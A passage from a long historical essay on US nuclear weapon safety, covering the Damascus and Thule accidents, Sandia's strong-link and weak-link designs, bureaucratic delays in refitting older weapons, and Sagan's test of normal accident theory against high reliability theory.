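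The Air Force waited for hours, then sent two men in protective suits, David Livingston and Jeff Kennedy, into the complex to measure the vapor. The readings were dangerously high, and the men withdrew. They were then ordered to go back and switch on an exhaust fan. Shortly after Livingston switched it on, at about three in the morning, the silo exploded. A spark from the fan may have set off the vapor, though nobody has proved it. Livingston died, and 21 other Air Force personnel were injured.

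The explosion blew off the silo's 740-ton door and threw the warhead about 600 feet. Specialists took until September 22 to make the warhead safe and truck it away. Its explosive had not detonated, and no radioactive material had escaped.

The firing system stayed safe partly by design, because the missile had never launched and the warhead had not received the signals it needed to arm. The outcome for the explosive, and so for the plutonium, seems to have been mostly chance. The explosive survived the blast and a long fall inside a reentry vehicle built to protect it from the heat and stress of hitting the atmosphere, not from an exploding silo. The explosion also threw the warhead clear of the fire, and on another trajectory it could have burned in the wreckage.

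Sandia had already put the B53 bomb, a close relative of the Damascus warhead, on a short list of weapons whose safety needed attention on a "time-urgent basis", according to the National Security Archive. The list also included the B28, the type of bomb at Palomares. The concern was that severe accidents would affect these weapons' electrical systems unpredictably. This hazard is different from a one-point explosion, and a warhead in a burning silo could have faced both.

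### Popcorn

One-point safety applies to a single weapon, but bombers carried as many as four or five, and storage bunkers held more. From at least 1960, scientists at Los Alamos worried that an explosion in one weapon could set off its neighbors in turn, whether in a bomb bay, a convoy or a bunker. They called the problem "popcorn". The National Security Archive found it described in the safety history by William Stevens of Sandia.

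The danger grows as the detonation spreads from one weapon to the next. The first weapon's high explosive detonates, with little or no nuclear yield. The blast and fragments then strike the weapon beside it, perhaps over a wide area instead of at one point, and set off its explosive too. A broad or multiple detonation can compress a core better than a single-point one. If the second weapon gives even a small nuclear yield, it emits a burst of neutrons, which may reach a third weapon just as its core is being compressed. The Nevada testers had added extra neutrons at that moment to get the highest yield from a one-point test.

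The trigger could also be deliberate. American units overseas had procedures for destroying their weapons if an enemy was about to capture them, and one method was to detonate the high explosive. That is acceptable only if the result is a conventional explosion. With several weapons close together, popcorn might cause a nuclear explosion on an ally's territory.

Accidents offer some evidence on the first step. The 1963 explosion at the Texas storage site began when one weapon's explosive caught fire by itself while workers were taking it apart, and set off the rest in the building. This showed that neighboring explosives can detonate one another, although no cores were in place. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana and caught fire with five weapons aboard. Parts of all five burned without a reported detonation, so the accident did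 not test the later steps. The Thule accident may have tested them, if the explosive in its four bombs detonated. It produced no nuclear yield, but one case with one arrangement of bombs is weak evidence about a crowded bunker.

Los Alamos returned to the problem in 1975, when a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission warned that "there may be a problem". Designers' progress on it since then is not public. The U.S. Department of Energy order of 2026 still applies its numerical limit only to a detonation at one point, and it lists "multipoint safety" among the improvements that researchers should pursue.

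## How weapons were made safer, and how long it took

A weapon that is one-point safe can still produce a nuclear explosion if its own firing system sets off all the detonators together. Sandia's engineers worked on this danger from the late 1950s and had a sound solution by 1970, but twenty years later bombers on alert still carried a missile warhead without it. Much of what outsiders know about the delay comes from Stevens (2001), *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (S2C is Sandia's shorthand for safety, security and use control). Stevens ran the department that produced the new design, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

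### Guarding against mistakes and rogue crews

In a 1959 survey, Carl Carlson called safety a matter of "playing percentages", and he thought the electrical systems of bombs and bombers offered the best chance of improving the percentages. A crew member could arm a bomb from the navigator's control box with two simple switch movements. If a bomb had armed by mistake, nobody could return it to "safe" without switching the power back on. Sandia designed a better box, but the armed services declined at first to pay for it.

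Carlson also wanted switches that respond to the conditions of flight. In a missile warhead, such a switch closes only under the acceleration of a launch, so a handler on the ground cannot complete the arming sequence by accident. Sandia's staff tactlessly called them "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. Technicians nevertheless fitted the switches to existing warheads between 1959 and 1961, which was quick by later standards.

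In October 1961 Sandia issued another report, which Delfred Olson drafted and Stevens finished. It covered deliberate misuse as well as accidents, because allied crews were about to train with American weapons in their own countries. According to the National Security Archive, Olson and Stevens recommended a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon, and coded controls to prevent unauthorized use. They also wanted designers to keep the detonators isolated from every source of energy. Strategic Air Command already had a "Two-Man Policy" on its bombers in 1959.

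In 1958 Fred Iklé of RAND, a research organization working for the Air Force, suggested sealing a lock inside the warhead. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, which the Pentagon named permissive action links, for American weapons in NATO countries. The lock interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the right code, and later models disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. It protects against thieves and rogue crews but does much less in a crash, where damaged wiring might carry current around the lock.

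Many officers resented the locks. On a tour of NATO bases in the late 1960s, Stevens met open hostility over them, and a Livermore colleague who kept promoting use controls could not get clearance for the trip.

Safety reviews sometimes depended on one stubborn person. In 1970 Richard Shay, the Atomic Energy Commission's member of a group reviewing the Navy's Polaris missiles, believed that a knowledgeable sailor could tamper with the metal shields around the launch circuits and launch a missile. After the Navy proposed some changes, the military members who had sided with Shay dropped their objections, but he held out alone and arranged a demonstration of how easily someone could get through the shields. The Navy then had to make changes across the fleet that cost millions of dollars.

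### Ending airborne alert

The fastest reduction in accident risk came from a change in operations. Strategic Air Command cut back airborne alert after the Palomares accident in 1966 and ended it after a B-52 with four bombs aboard crashed near Thule, Greenland, on January 21, 1968. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) dates the end of airborne alert to the day after the crash.

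The official reasons were cost and strategy. According to Stevens, a high-level review after Palomares found that the flights were expensive and getting more so, and that missiles on land and in submarines had taken over the targets that needed a fast strike. Stevens qualifies this explanation with "supposedly". It fits the 1966 cutback reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why the flights stopped in the week of the Thule crash, since neither the budget nor the missile force changed that week.

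Ending the airborne alert flights stopped the activity that had led to the Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule crashes, though it did not change the bombs. The official list has no crash of a nuclear-armed bomber after Thule. Loaded bombers stayed parked beside runways until 1991, so the remaining risk was mostly from fires and electrical faults on the ground.

### One in a million of what?

Before 1968, a typical Pentagon requirement limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million during storage, transport and handling. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's channel to the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed that the figure had no unit. If it meant one in a million per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 weapons would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which Walske thought no official could accept. Sandia's designers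 told him they had meant one in a million for one weapon in one accident.

They settled on separate limits for ordinary conditions and accidents, which Walske issued on March 14, 1968. Stevens reprints the text.

| Situation | Highest acceptable probability of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before launch | 1 in 1 billion per warhead lifetime |
| Abnormal environment, before launch | 1 in 1 million per warhead exposure or accident |
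| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

The National Security Archive's summary of R. N. Brodie's 1987 review of the safety program gives the limit differently, as one in a million per year for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more, in both normal and abnormal environments. Walske's letter, the primary source, sets the one-in-a-million limit for a single weapon in a single accident.

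The Archive's version may be a conversion of the limit for normal conditions, which is one in a billion per weapon. For 10,000 weapons, that comes to one in 100,000 over their lifetime, the figure Walske was prepared to defend. Over ten years of service, that is one in a million a year.

The yearly risk allowed by the accident limit depends on how many accidents happen. Sandia's count of weapons in significant accidents and incidents averages about 66 a year. If each of those weapons had only just met Walske's limit, the chance of a nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 15,000 each year.

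Walske's limits applied to new weapons, and he wrote that he did not expect them to add to development time or cost. Thousands of existing bombs and warheads stayed as they were.

### What fire does to a circuit

Nobody could show by analysis that an existing weapon met a limit of one in a million. Military contractors submitted fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of failures could lead to an accident, with probabilities as low as one in a hundred billion. Stevens knew that no data could support such numbers. His staff analyzed the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, which had about as much switching as an early nuclear weapon, and found far more ways it could fail than anyone could check.

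Sandia's tests then undercut the old assumption that a short to ground would disable a weapon. Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia heated and overloaded the plastics that insulate and encase weapon circuits. Within a certain range of temperature and time, the plastic charred and began to conduct electricity. Current could then pass between circuits that the designers had kept apart, so a wiring diagram no longer reliably showed where current would go.

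One of the damaged circuit boards came from the W72, a warhead for the Walleye guided bomb that had just gone into production. Sandia had production stopped, recalled the five or so finished units and added fuses. Recalling so few weapons was easy, but thousands of older ones were already on alert or in storage.

### Strong links and weak links

Stevens wanted a design whose safety didn't depend on calculated probabilities. He thought an engineer should be able to put a safety part on the table, state how it would behave in a fire and invite skeptics to prove the prediction wrong. By mid-1969 a group under Stan Spray had worked out such a design, which Sandia developed into what it now calls Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

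The detonators and the parts that fire them sit inside a metal barrier that keeps out stray electricity, including lightning. Power can enter only through strong links, switches that keep blocking it in conditions that would destroy ordinary parts.

One strong link closes only when it receives a unique signal, typically a fixed pattern of 24 pulses of two kinds. A wrong pulse locks the device. Designers choose a pattern that accidents and ordinary electrical equipment are very unlikely to produce. Wolfgang notes, for example, that they avoid the voltages of commercial power supplies. The arm/safe switch in the Goldsboro bombs had needed only a plain 28-volt signal. Robert Peurifoy, then a manager at Sandia, proposed replacing that signal in 1966. A second strong link usually responds to the conditions of flight, so a crew's signal alone cannot arm the weapon.

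A weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails early in an accident. The capacitor that stores the firing energy is a common choice. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a sprinkler head that melts long before the steel around it does. In a fuel fire the protection should work like this:

1. Insulation outside the barrier chars, and stray current flows through wiring where it doesn't belong.
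2. The strong links block the current, because it doesn't have the right pattern.
3. The weapon heats up, and the weak link fails permanently while the strong links are still sound.
4. If the fire later destroys the strong links or the barrier, the weapon can no longer store enough energy to fire its detonators.

Designers place the weak link close to the strong links so that they heat up together. In a cooler part of the weapon, the weak link might outlast the strong links it is meant to back up.

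Designers also want the two strong links to fail independently. Two independent barriers that each fail once in a thousand accidents will both fail once in a million. Wolfgang explains that testing a single barrier to one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the number of weapons. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if no single event can defeat both barriers, a condition the paired switches at Goldsboro did not meet.

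### Safer explosive and fire-resistant pits

Strong and weak links don't stop a weapon's high explosive from detonating and scattering plutonium. Between 1968 and 1970, in a project called Crescent, Sandia and Los Alamos tried to design a bomb with a case tough enough to protect the explosive in a severe crash. The case made the bomb several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, and Stevens doubted that the Air Force would want it. The project also produced an early switch operated by a train of pulses.

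In 1972 a group from both laboratories recommended changing the explosive instead. Insensitive high explosive, based on a compound called TATB, is so hard to set off that a fuel fire or a crash is very unlikely to detonate it. It has about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive, so a weapon needs more of it, which is a much bigger drawback in a missile warhead than in a large bomb.

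A fire can also release plutonium without any explosion. In a fire-resistant pit, a metal shell with a high melting point surrounds the plutonium and contains it if it melts. The shell can withstand burning jet fuel, at about 1,000 degrees Celsius, for some hours. It may not withstand burning missile propellant, which is much hotter, and it gives no protection if the high explosive detonates.

### The Fowler letter

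As a department manager in the 1960s, Peurifoy refused to publish a colleague's call for reform of Sandia's safety work because he thought it was poorly supported. He became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of that year, after reviewing what the fire tests meant for weapons in service, he wanted to refit the B28, B43 and B57 bombs and an early model of the B61.

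The first resistance came from inside Sandia. At a management meeting in February 1974, vice presidents Tom Cook and Al Narath argued that a refit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money should go to research. Their view prevailed. Glenn Fowler, the vice president Peurifoy reported to, then briefed General Ernest Graves, who headed military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission. Graves didn't commit himself, so Fowler put the concern on record in a letter to him dated November 15, 1974.

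Fowler proposed retiring or refitting seven types of air-delivered weapon over ten years, and replacing four more with new designs. Until then, he wanted the secretary of defense to know the risk of keeping these weapons on ground alert. He also wanted the commission to recommend limiting such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". By Stevens's account, the response was mostly to delay by requesting detailed studies.

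Graves and Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic matters and a former Sandia manager, went to Sandia to see the evidence. Spray showed them weapon parts that fire and crushing had damaged in tests and in real accidents, including a charred circuit board. The presentation became known as the "burned-board briefing". Stevens writes that the two men were so angry that their comments "defied reason". According to the National Security Archive, the officials took the briefing as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile.

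The briefing did have some effect. Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, who later wrote the 1987 review, soon pushed to make insensitive explosive mandatory in the B77, the only new weapon then in development. Sandia kept giving the briefing, and about 5,000 people had seen it by 1990.

### Approval in principle

A joint study of the whole stockpile followed in 1975 and 1976. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's review, the study's reviewers could not determine how unsafe the weapons were in some kinds of accident. This could have been a reason to replace the entire arsenal, but senior officials decided that, since no accidental nuclear detonation had happened, they could study the matter further and make improvements as new weapons arrived.

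Relying on new weapons to improve safety also risked delay. The Pentagon canceled the B77 in December 1977 because it cost too much. Livermore, its designer, blamed the price partly on the new safety system, but Stevens writes that later reviews attributed it to the number of untried technologies in the bomb.

In March 1979 the Pentagon accepted the goal of improving the stockpile's safety but preferred replacing old weapons to refitting them. It allowed refits only if they didn't interfere with producing new weapons. It approved two of the programs on the Energy Department's list, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and wanted to exclude 17 more. Technicians eventually refitted three types. Several others met the safety goals because the military retired them early or changed how it deployed them.

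Even a modern bomb could lose part of its protection on an old aircraft. In 1977 the B61-5 became the first weapon to reach production with most of the new safety features. The F-4 fighter, one of the aircraft assigned to carry it, lacked the equipment to send the bomb its arming signals, so the Air Force had required a switch on the bomb's casing that could bypass one of its two safety devices. Under the proposed rules, crews would set the switch to bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it there while the aircraft was on alert.

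Sandia objected to the rules in December 1977. Electrical faults in F-4s had sent stray voltages to bombs several times in the previous four years, and in one case had operated a bomb's safety component. A review team that visited an air base in West Germany recommended approving the rules anyway. Leon Smith, Sandia's representative, thought crews could safely wait until just before takeoff to set the bypass. Sandia didn't take the dispute further, partly because the F-4 was about to give up its nuclear role.

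### The Grand Forks fire

On September 15, 1980, three days before the Damascus accident, an engine caught fire on a B-52 standing alert at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The bomber carried B28 bombs and short-range attack missiles with W69 warheads, neither of which had the new safety devices. A strong wind blew the flames away from the fuselage for about three hours, until a firefighter climbed aboard and shut off the fuel (Eric Schlosser, *Command and Control*).

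The fire is not on the official list of accidents because it didn't reach a weapon. The weapons' safety depended mainly on the wind direction. Sandia had warned for years about what a prolonged fire might do to weapons of these types, and in April its president, Morgan Sparks, had told a House committee that the budget left out the money requested for the improvement program.

After the two accidents, the Air Force began to listen to Sandia. General Howard Leaf, its inspector general, took up the matter in early 1981, and the Air Force improved firefighting at its bomber bases and changed how crews started engines on alert aircraft. Leaf also hired a consultant, Harold Smith, who became the Pentagon's senior official for atomic matters in 1993. Smith concluded that shorts to ground would make the older weapons inoperable. This was essentially the 1950s assumption that the charred boards had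 discredited, and Stevens calls it naive.

### The W69 and the Drell panel

The W69 stayed on alert bombers for another decade. In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, asked the Energy Department to bring the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body overseeing the stockpile, to Sandia for a briefing on its older weapons. He got no reply. A panel under the consultant Gordon Moe reported that attention to safety had waned. In the spring of 1989 Sandia's departing president, Irwin Welber, also wrote to the department. He softened the draft and addressed it to a lower-ranking official, but he got no reply either.

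Progress came after Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989 and heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn promised to raise the issue with James Watkins, the new secretary of energy, and Moe later briefed Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. In the spring of 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned about the W69, and in May the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile that carried it on alert. In June Cheney ordered the missile off the bombers while a safety study was under way, and on December 9 he permanently banned loading it in peacetime.

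Sandia had long argued that nobody could calculate how older weapons would behave in an accident. The Pentagon insisted that the W69 study produce numbers, and the numbers supported Sandia's judgment that the weapon was not safe enough.

The House Armed Services Committee had also asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to assess the whole arsenal. Stevens calls their December 1990 report the first broad public account of how the United States managed nuclear weapon safety. The panel found that only about a quarter of the arsenal had insensitive explosive, and it urged the government to improve safety by retiring, modifying or replacing older weapons. The ban on the W69 made another likely recommendation unnecessary.

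| Step | Year | Years after the strong-link idea |
|---|---|---|
| Spray's group works out strong and weak links | 1969 | 0 |
| Fowler asks for refits and limits on alerts | 1974 | 5 |
| First weapon with most of the new features reaches production | 1977 | 8 |
| Pentagon accepts the improvement plan in principle | 1979 | 10 |
| Cheney takes the W69 off alert bombers | 1990 | 21 |

Some of the delay was ordinary engineering time. The 16 years between Fowler's letter and the W69 ban are harder to excuse, because taking a weapon off alert requires no new technology. The planned replacements were repeatedly delayed, and the W69 came off the bombers before any was ready, which weakens any defense based on waiting for them. Defenders of the policy could also argue that removing missiles from alert weakened deterrence during the Cold War.

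### What today's weapons have and lack

Every type of weapon in today's American arsenal is believed to have strong and weak links, but few have all the other features. The table is based on unclassified accounts, which leave out many details.

| Weapon | Carrier | Insensitive explosive | Fire-resistant pit | Coded lock in the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B61 bomb | Bombers and fighters | Yes | No | Yes |
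| B83 bomb | Bombers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| W80 warhead | Air-launched cruise missile | Yes | No | Yes |
| W87 warhead | Minuteman III missile | Yes | Yes | No |
| W78 warhead | Minuteman III missile | No | No | No |
| W76 and W88 warheads | Trident submarine missile | No | No | No |

Missile warheads rely on codes and keys in the launch system instead of a lock in the weapon. The larger safety gap is in the Trident warheads, which sit close to a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate. In the 1980s the Navy chose conventional explosive for the W88 over the heavier insensitive type because a lighter warhead let the missile fly farther. When the Energy Department refurbished the W88 in the 2020s, it replaced the aging explosive with new conventional explosive. Switching to the insensitive type would have meant redesigning the warhead's first stage.

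Some critics doubt that such upgrades are worth their price. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper on the website of the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization in New Mexico, puts their benefit per dollar several orders of magnitude below that of other federal safety spending. The bomb that fell on Mars Bluff in 1958 injured six people, contrary to the paper's claim that no one, except possibly clean-up crews, is known to have been injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident. The paper's comparison with other causes of accidental death also assumes that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion can be estimated, which the stockpile study of the 1970s could not do. The cost argument is stronger for plutonium contamination, where Palomares gives some idea of the likely damage, than for a nuclear explosion, which is very unlikely but would cause enormous loss.

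## Why organizations missed hazards: normal accidents and high reliability

By the early 1970s Sandia's engineers knew that fire could defeat the safety circuits of older weapons, yet bombers carrying those weapons stayed on alert until 1990. Particular officials were responsible for some of that delay. Two schools of organizational research offer broader explanations but disagree about how much any organization can do to avoid such failures. According to normal accident theory, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, while high reliability theory holds that well-designed and well-managed organizations can run hazardous systems almost without serious accidents.

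Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested normal accident theory against high reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which draws on formerly classified records of American nuclear operations. Researchers still disagree about whether his evidence is enough to choose between them.

### The two theories

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, his starting point is that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. They add backups and alarms, which catch most failures. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and bring down the system. Perrow calls this a system accident, and he thinks two properties together make a system prone to it:

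- interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see
- tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it

A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even when they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher. Three Mile Island was both complex and tightly coupled. Four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them on its own, but together the failures produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half the core melted.

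Perrow calls such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often. He doubts that trying harder will prevent them, and he wants society to abandon, shrink or redesign the systems whose accidents could be catastrophic. His chart of technologies puts nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. These systems need central control because tight coupling leaves no time to consult and only the people at the top see the whole system. They also need local control because they are complex, and only the people on the spot can make sense of a strange failure. Perrow thinks one organization may be unable to have both.

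High reliability theory grew out of research at Berkeley in the 1980s. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organizations that did dangerous work with few disasters, including air traffic control, a power grid and two aircraft carriers. Their shared assumption, in a sentence of Sagan's that Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* reprints, is that good organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". They credited the organizations' records to four practices:

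- Leaders put safety first and tell everyone so, consistently.
- Equipment and people back each other up. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.
- Front-line staff can act on their own judgment, within a strong shared culture. The lowest-ranking sailor on deck can call off a landing.
- The organization studies its accidents and near misses, and rehearses failures it has not yet had.

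### How Sagan tested them

American nuclear forces look like an easy case for high reliability theory because they had money, strict discipline, firm civilian control and, as far as the public knew, an excellent record. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan argues that the United States is therefore a tough test for a pessimistic theory of organizations, so problems that appear there are likely to be worse elsewhere.

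Both theories are compatible with a record of no accidental nuclear explosions, at least for a few decades, but they differ on what the files should contain. If the high reliability school is right, the files should show few close calls, with corrections after each one. If Perrow is right, they should show many close calls, some of them unknown to senior commanders, and some safeguards that themselves caused trouble.

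| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory | An example from Sagan's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does safety come first? | Yes, and the whole organization knows it | It competes with readiness, careers and each unit's own aims | In 1962 officers broke missile safety rules to be able to launch faster |
| Do backups help? | They make a reliable whole from fallible parts | They add complexity and hidden shared failures | A bomber guarding a radar station could have imitated an attack on it |
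| Does a strong culture help? | Trained staff handle surprises well | Loyalty also encourages cover-ups | Someone altered the evidence of the 1962 violation |
| Does the organization learn? | Yes, from accidents and near misses | Blame and secrecy limit what it learns | Commanders repeated several of the 1962 practices in 1973 |

The three 1962 incidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis. At the start of the crisis, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. According to Sagan, nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and misread the launch.

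During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them independently, a serious breach of the safety rules. Someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities when investigators came. On October 28, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned that a radar operator had put a test tape into the system only after no explosion occurred.

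Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of the three incidents, and used several of them again in its brief nuclear alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. On November 9, 1979, as in 1962, people mistook test data for a real attack, though the computers were different. NORAD reported a Soviet missile attack, and an official woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive traces the apparent cause to routine testing.

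Sagan's evidence that close calls were frequent is stronger than his evidence of how close they came to causing war. The Tampa report, for example, was disproved within minutes, when the predicted explosion did not happen, and nobody seems to have acted on it.

### The Thule crash

Sagan's best case is the B-52 crash near Thule Air Base in Greenland on January 21, 1968. In the late 1950s the United States began building a large radar at Thule to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic, and Strategic Air Command planned to launch its bombers if the radar gave a warning. But if the data from Thule stopped, commanders would not know whether a communications line had failed or the Soviet Union had destroyed the station as the first step of an attack.

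NORAD responded by installing "bomb alarm" sensors at the radar station to report a nuclear explosion there. Strategic Air Command wanted more certainty and, according to Sagan, a source of warning that it controlled itself. It therefore kept a B-52 circling nearby day and night, so that the crew could look at the station and report by radio. Air Force Times' *The last flight of Hobo 28* (2017) describes the assignment, known as Hard Head. The bomber flew a holding pattern at 35,000 feet, carrying the documents the crew would need to strike the Soviet Union. Because these aircraft belonged to the airborne alert force, each also carried four hydrogen bombs, which the crew did not need for watching the station.

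A crew member had stowed foam seat cushions near a heating vent. When the crew let in more hot air from the engines to warm the cabin, the cushions caught fire. The crew emptied the extinguishers without putting out the fire. Smoke filled the cabin, and the electrical power failed before they could make an emergency landing at Thule. Six of the seven men ejected and survived. Leonard Svitenko, the co-pilot, had given up his ejection seat to a relief pilot and died trying to bail out through a hatch. The empty bomber flew over the base, turned and hit the sea ice about seven miles to the west.

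According to The Black Vault's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 Crash with 4 Hydrogen Bombs On Board*, the impact detonated the bombs' conventional explosive and scattered their nuclear material. Most later accounts agree, although the Pentagon mentioned only fire in its 1981 summary. The clean-up lasted until September 13 and cost $9.4 million, according to Military.com's *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026). Officials estimated that the clean-up removed 90 percent of the plutonium.

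Strategic Air Command announced that all four bombs had been destroyed, but searchers could not find part of one bomb's second stage, even with a small submarine that August. A Danish study in 2009 concluded that no complete bomb was missing. Denmark had publicly barred nuclear weapons from its territory, but its prime minister had privately raised no objection in 1957 to having them in Greenland. Danes did not learn this until 1995.

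The crash could have looked like an attack in two ways. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear yield close to the station, the sensors would have correctly reported a nuclear explosion at Thule. The radar would probably have gone silent at the same moment, as would the bomber whose crew was there to explain what had happened. Sagan writes that nobody at the Pentagon or Strategic Air Command had imagined this. If the bomber had hit the station without a nuclear explosion, both the radar and the bomber would have gone silent, leaving the bomb alarm as the only source of information.

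The bomb alarm was vulnerable too. Wentworth, a contributor to a website on Cold War communications, relays a story from a late friend who worked at Thule in the building where the undersea cable came ashore. The alarm's wiring ran through that building, and the friend said the bomber narrowly missed it. The story is second-hand, and the aircraft came down miles away, so "narrowly" can only describe its pass over the base. But the building was a single point where one crash could have cut the alarm.

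War was still unlikely to follow. The bombs were designed to be one-point safe, and none produced a nuclear yield. Radars in Alaska and England would have shown no wave of incoming missiles, and bombers that took off on a false warning could turn back. Sagan's narrower claim, that the military had added a safeguard without noticing that it could cause a false alarm, is much harder to dispute. After the crash, civilian officials canceled airborne alert, but Strategic Air Command kept plans to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

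### Backups that fail together

Sagan's conference paper *Limits of safety* (1995) condenses his results into three limits on safety: redundancy that hides shared failures, tight coupling, and members of the organization who put narrow interests first.

Backups help little if one event can defeat them all, as with the paired switches at Goldsboro. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and a crash at the Thule station might have caused one. In a clearer example from nuclear power, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the case to illustrate Perrow's point that a safety device can itself cause an accident.

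Redundancy is harder to judge when the backups are people rather than machines. Sagan later gave three reasons why adding guards to a nuclear site might not make it safer: a new guard might be a thief (a common-mode error), guards may leave the work to one another (social shirking), and managers who feel well protected may take more risks (overcompensation). He called this "the problem of redundancy problem".

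Other specialists disagreed about how much this matters. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards, unlike spare parts, affect one another's performance, and thought the same problem arises almost anywhere managers decide how many people to assign to a critical task. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start from a risk analysis. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple site, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that the reasoning is sound, but not how often real guards behave this way.

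### Too little time

Tight coupling in a nuclear force is partly deliberate. Commanders want retaliation to follow an attack quickly, so they remove the delays in which someone might notice a mistake. Sagan estimates that the time to check a warning fell from many hours in the bomber era to about thirty minutes once the superpowers had intercontinental missiles, and to less than ten minutes after missile submarines began patrolling near the superpowers' coasts in the 1970s.

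Governments can loosen this coupling because much of it is a choice. Sagan recommended that the United States and Russia become more like some newer nuclear states, with very small forces, weapon components stored apart from delivery systems, and civilian organizations in charge of the warheads. That would restore some of the separation that sealed-pit weapons ended, but it would also slow any response.

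### Interests that block learning

An organization learns from an accident only if someone reports it honestly and someone with authority wants to know. Sagan argues that these conditions are often not met. Senior officers have reason to blame the operator, because that clears them of responsibility and firing an operator is cheaper than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting mistakes. A strong military culture can make the problem worse by encouraging members to protect the organization's reputation and dismiss outsiders.

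After the Damascus missile explosion in 1980, the Air Force asserted that David Livingston, who had died, had turned on the exhaust fan without orders. Jeff Kennedy, who was with him, strongly disputed this. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's book on the accident, cites the episode as an example of an organization blaming the victim instead of the designers or senior officers.

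Information also failed to reach people who needed it and had no interest in hiding it. Robert Peurifoy and William Stevens of Sandia were among the people best placed to use the military's 1967 compilation of accidents and incidents, but neither saw it until Schlosser obtained it decades later.

Nobody had to suppress the compilation to keep it from the engineers, because a secret document goes only to the people on its distribution list. This fits another idea Sagan takes from organization theory, "bounded rationality", which means that organizations work through routines and see only part of their surroundings.

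Stevens's history of the safety effort met a similar obstacle. According to the National Security Archive, he wanted the lowest possible classification so that many government weapons specialists could read it, but Sandia gave it a higher one. He then wrote a shorter version, and the Department of Energy raised the classification of that too.

Dissent also got results in some cases. In the 1980s Stevens formally objected to the Army's plans for the Pershing II missile. Its launch exercises ran a computerized countdown that stopped one second before takeoff, and he feared that someone could use it for an unauthorized launch. John Wagner, an Army captain who had worked at Sandia, solved the problem with a device on the first stage that needed a coded signal. Knowing both organizations probably helped him.

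### Replies and counter-replies

La Porte and Rochlin answered Sagan in a 1994 journal symposium on his book. They mainly objected that he had tested a theory they did not hold, and La Porte called himself a strawman in the title of his comment. They had studied a few organizations that did better than expected and described the practices those organizations shared. They had not claimed that these practices guarantee safety or that nuclear commands followed them.

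This is a fair objection to Sagan's framing, but it makes the high reliability findings less useful to managers. If the practices don't guarantee safety, managers need to know when they work, and the original studies covered too few organizations to show this.

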